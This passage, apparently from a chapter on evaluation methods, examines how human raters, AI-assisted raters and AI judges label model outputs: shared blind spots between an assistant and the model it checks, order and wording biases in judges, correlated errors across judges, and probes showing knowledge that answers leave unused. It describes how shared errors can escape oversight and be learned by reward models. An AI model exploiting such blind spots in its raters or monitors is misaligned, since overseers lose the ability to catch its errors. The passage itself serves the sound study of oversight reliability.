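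The main worry is that the assistant may make the same mistakes as the model it helps to judge. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and unaided raters catch 40 of them. With an assistant, raters catch every error that it doesn't share, because it flags them, but only 10% of the errors that it shares, because it approves them. If half the errors are shared, assisted raters catch 55. If more than two-thirds are shared, they catch fewer than they would have caught alone.

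Even in the better case, all 45 missed errors are of the shared kind. A reward model could learn to approve them, just as it could learn Ana's preference for confident answers. Adding raters who use the same assistant wouldn't help.

Researchers partly know how much real models' errors overlap. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, and of about 0.41 between the errors of unaided people and those of either model. If someone could always pick the right answer whenever at least one source had it, combining a person with a model would give the right answer on 78% to 79% of held-out items, and combining the two models would do so on 75%. An assistant from another developer therefore gives some protection against shared errors, but less than an independent human judgment does.

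The 2024 critique study could not detect this problem. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same trained model, so they may well have shared blind spots. But people had either inserted the known bugs or already found them, so neither set included natural errors that both the critic and human raters would miss. To find such errors, a developer needs to have some answers checked by slower means, such as full test suites or a panel of specialists.

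Sending people only the items where the AI is unsure doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI can be confident in a shared error. The method worked for Jain and colleagues' fact-checking, where the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the mixed human and AI verdicts averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

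A developer can keep some of the benefits of both assisted and unassisted rating by having raters label a random share of items without help and comparing those labels with the assisted ones. When the labels differ, a specialist can check which is right. If the assisted labels are usually right on questions about drug interactions but usually wrong on unsafe plans, the developer can keep the assistant for the drug questions and remove it for the plans.

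## Using AI models as the raters

A developer can also have a language model, known as an AI judge, give the labels. The judge doesn't skim at the end of a long afternoon as Ben does, and a second verdict costs little, so consistency seems easy to achieve. But it is still unclear whether the judge's policy fits the criterion, just as it is for Ana.

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of three doctoral students and six language models, including GPT-4. They judged which answer was better in each of 300 pairs of Chinese answers to questions from university subjects.

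| Who is compared | Range of agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 76.7–80.0% | 78.4% |
| Two models | 89.6–96.0% | 92.7% |
| A person and a model | 74.3–90.3% | 82.9% |

Thirteen of the 15 pairs of models agreed on more than 90% of the answers. They agreed more often than the students partly because the methods differed. Each model scored both answers on four qualities, once in each order, and a formula averaged the scores. The students gave one overall verdict and could call a tie.

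The students agreed with the models slightly more often than with one another, which would happen even if the models' only advantage was consistency. Suppose all nine raters had the same usual choice for each pair and differed only in how often they flipped. The earlier formula for raters with different flip rates then predicts that a person and a model would agree on about 85% of pairs. The actual figure was 83%, though the students' ties make this a rough comparison. So consistency alone could explain most of the gap. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences, but they had no independent record of which answers were correct.

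### The same verdict on a rerun

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open models as raters, without randomness in their choice of words. Repeating the same prompt for 100 pairs of answers changed no verdicts. Swapping the order of the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

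Other judges give different verdicts even when the input stays the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero and then repeated the run. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran each of two judges ten times. One gave the same verdict in every rerun on 92.5% of items and the other on 76% to 82%, so most of the variation came from a minority of items, as it probably does with human raters.

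Repeated runs can average out this kind of noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. But the vote only recovers the judge's usual verdict under one prompt, so it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as one toward whichever answer comes first.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether 25 judges kept their verdicts when a question was reworded. For example, one prompt asks whether a statement is factually correct, and its partner asks whether the statement is accurate. Compared with repeating the same prompt, rewording it lowered agreement by an average of 18 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 6 points for factual statements, 5 for preferences between answers and 3 for the relevance of passages. The average for each task excludes judges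 that gave the same verdict to a repeated prompt less than 90% of the time. Nobody independently checked that each pair of prompts asks for the same judgment, so a few of the changed verdicts may be justified.

Individual results show how far apart the two kinds of stability can be:

| Judge and task | Changed on an identical rerun | Changed after a new order or wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, choosing between answers | 0% | 30% (order) |
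| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between answers | 0% | 43% (order) |
| Claude Haiku, factual statements | 0% | 4% (wording) |
| Llama 3 8B, coherence ratings | 0% | 33% (wording) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, coherence ratings | 33% | 38% (wording) |

Lowering the temperature can make a judge more consistent across reruns but less consistent across wordings of the prompt. Suppose a judge calls a borderline answer safe 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another. Two runs with the first wording agree 52% of the time, and a run with the first wording agrees with a run with the second 48% of the time. At temperature zero, the judge always answers "safe" under the first wording and "unsafe" under the second, so agreement across reruns rises to 100% and agreement across wordings falls to zero. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also found that a judge can gain one kind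 of stability while losing the other.

In the lens model, the order of the answers and the wording of the question are cues with no validity. A judge that relies on them in the same way every time has perfect retest agreement but a lower $G$, just like Ana. A developer should therefore measure an AI judge's flip rate when the answers are swapped and when the question is reworded in several ways. Comparing response formats may also help, because *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges' separate scores for two answers often contradict their direct choice between them.

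Passing these tests is only weak evidence of accuracy. On a larger set of 534 difficult pairs, the verdicts that stayed the same after Shaik and colleagues' swap were correct 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 47% to 51% for the first verdicts on the other pairs.

### Agreement from shared training

Models from one company often share training data and methods, and models from different companies probably have much in common too. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's estimate that nine leading judges from seven model families provide only about as much information as two independent votes, because their errors are correlated.

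In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) give an example of errors that many models share. They tested 50 open models on difficult pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. Even when averaged over both orders of the answers, the verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, and 72% of the judges did worse than chance. The same models had a median accuracy of 89% on the easy pairs. Random errors can't push a judge's accuracy below 50%, so many of these models must have favored the same misleading features. A vote among them would not remove that error, just as a vote among human raters doesn't remove the errors they share.

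Training can also increase agreement without adding much accuracy. Laubrock compared models' judgments of whether hotel reviews were genuine before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Among five models trained mainly for conversation, the average correlation between judgments, calculated separately for positive and negative reviews, rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Some models became more accurate and others less, and most stayed close to chance. In a closer analysis of four models, all the assistants treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no relation to whether a review was genuine. They ignored first-person pronouns, the most informative single cue.

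### What a model represents and what it answers

When the rater is a person, researchers see the cues and the judgments and have to infer the knowledge that connects them. They can also examine the computation in between if the rater is an open model, so Laubrock splits the judge's side of the lens model into two lenses. The first covers how the AI model encodes the text in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, and the second covers how it turns those activations into an answer.

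Laubrock tested six base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the assistants their developers had made from them. Their main task was to say whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

To test the first lens, Laubrock trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the activations at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The probes learned from correctly labeled texts and then classified texts from sources they had not seen. For the second lens, Laubrock compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answers "AI" and "human", averaged over both orders of the options. The same measure of sensitivity applies to both:

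$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;z(\text{AUC})$$

AUC is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text, and $z$ converts that probability to a position on the normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means the judge does no better than guessing, and 1.35 corresponds to an AUC of 83%. A negative $d'$ means the judge usually gives the human text the higher "AI" score.

| Texts | Probes, median $d'$ | Base models' answers | Assistants' answers |
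|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The activations contained far more information about authorship than the answers reflected. Assistant training lowered the answers' sensitivity by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and it fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the change came when the model learned to imitate example answers. Later stages, including training on preferences, usually added little.

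The same training also helped models judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could separate true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but the answers of the base models OLMo 2 and Apertus had $d'$ values of only 0.80 and −0.88. After the imitation stage, these rose to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest value the test could measure.

Laubrock then changed the training data. Adding about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to 20,000 ordinary conversations gave OLMo 2 a $d'$ of 2.18 on the newspaper segments, compared with −0.06 when the added labels were random. On the chat messages, however, the correct news labels lowered $d'$ from −0.21 to −0.58, because the model had learned to rely on features that indicate AI writing in news but human writing in chats. The probes' results hardly changed.

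Whether the models "knew" who wrote the texts is debatable. A probe learns from the correct answers, and a classifier that only counted words did at least as well on the chats ($d' = 1.73$). The probe therefore shows that useful cues reached the activations, which is better evidence of what information is available than of $G$. The negated statements are stronger evidence of unused knowledge, because judging them requires knowing a fact about a city that the statement doesn't give.

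This separates two explanations of a low $G$ that are hard to tell apart in people. Ana would give the same labels whether she had never learned about warfarin or had learned about it but thought the question was about style. A pharmacology lesson would help only in the first case, while a clearer question or a few examples may be enough in the second. For the models, 16 labeled examples in the prompt reliably improved authorship judgments in 12 of 17 combinations of model and text type, while two examples hardly helped. Researchers can't probe Ana as they can a model, so they would have to reword her question or give her an explanatory note, as in the reactor example.

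The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may misread the question less often. In a pilot test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognized at most 14% of the chat messages they had written, but Opus's confidence ratings still ranked AI texts above human ones more often than chance. For the smaller models too, $d'$ describes a ranking, and many of them gave nearly every text the same final answer.

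### A court's policy and a bank's

A developer can compare a model's cue weights with an organization's even if the model is closed. Weller and Barkett (2026) did this in *Whose Alignment?* with 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions about the right to a fair trial. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no cues, such as delays or problems with access to a lawyer. Ten models then decided the cases, and the researchers estimated the weights behind the court's decisions and each model's.

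They compared the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Cosine similarity equals $G$ when the cues are uncorrelated and equally spread. The models' scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and neither price nor general benchmark results predicted them. Across all the conditions tested, models whose weights were closer to the court's also matched its decisions more often ($r = 0.85$).

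In one condition, the prompt described which cues the court had treated as strong, moderate or weak. Similarity rose for eight of the ten models, though the rise was statistically significant for only three. GPT-5.4-nano, which started lowest, rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. This description is the AI equivalent of task information, and it helped most where similarity had been lowest.

The method gave a very different result for 1,000 German consumer credit decisions. Five models had similarities between −0.25 and 0.06. On a balanced set of 600 cases, they matched 44% to 54% of the bank's decisions, while a regression on the same cues matched 71.5%. The models' decisions were still highly predictable from the cues (AUC above 0.90). Like the professionals who predicted violence, the models consistently applied a policy that had little relation to the criterion.

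Describing the bank's policy to the models raised the similarity to no more than 0.21. They gave more weight to the applicant's checking account and the length of the loan, but not to sex or foreign-worker status. The bank's historical policy also used those two factors, so a perfect match would have reproduced its discrimination. Safety training may have kept the models from giving them more weight, or the models may be poor at adopting a stated policy. Weller and Barkett can't tell which.

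Two organizations are too few to show which pattern is typical. Weighted sums of coded cues also have the same limits here as in the lens model. GPT-5.4-mini coded the court cases and also had the highest baseline similarity to the court. Its coding may reflect its own way of reading a case, which would favor it in the comparison.

### Dividing the work in a mixed panel

In the simplest mixed panel, people and models vote together, and the majority wins. Suppose the panel has two human raters and three models, and any two models agree on 92.7% of two-choice items, the average in Jin and colleagues' comparison. All three models will then agree on about 89% of items, and on those their shared policy determines the result however the human raters vote.

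It makes more sense for humans and AI judges to each do what they are better at. Experts can establish which answers are correct, and people with the authority to set policy can decide which policy a label should follow. The AI judge can then apply that standard to many items.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested something close to this arrangement, using 256 human labels to train a probe on each AI judge's activations. Across six judges and four benchmarks, the judges' own verdicts matched human labels 56.8% of the time. Averaging verdicts over both answer orders raised this to 60.0%, and telling the judges to ignore length and position raised it to 61.7%. The probes reached 68.2%. Almost all of their advantage came from benchmarks where surface features were misleading. On two tasks where judges scored single answers against a rubric, the probes gave no advantage.

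Measuring knowledge and consistency separately shows which labels should come from people and which from AI models. Suppose a rater's usual choice is correct on 95% of items, and her flip rate is 20%. An AI judge's usual choice is correct on 85% of items, and its flip rate across orders and wordings is 2%. The rater's single labels are right 77% of the time and the judge's about 84%, so the judge looks better even though the rater knows more. A majority vote of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time if their slips were independent, while running the judge five times would raise its accuracy only to 85%.

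The earlier study design, with 400 pairs and expert answers for 200 of them, can provide these figures if the AI judge labels every pair in both orders and under at least two wordings. The developer should also look at the items the judge gets wrong. If it misses 30 of the 200 and a majority of raters gets 20 of those right, the raters are adding knowledge the judge lacks. If they get only five right, adding raters won't help much, and those items need specialists or better information.

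As with AI assistance, the developer should compare results by subject and have people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including those that stay the same when the order or wording changes. The developer should also repeat the test whenever the model changes, because further training can improve one kind of judgment and worsen another.
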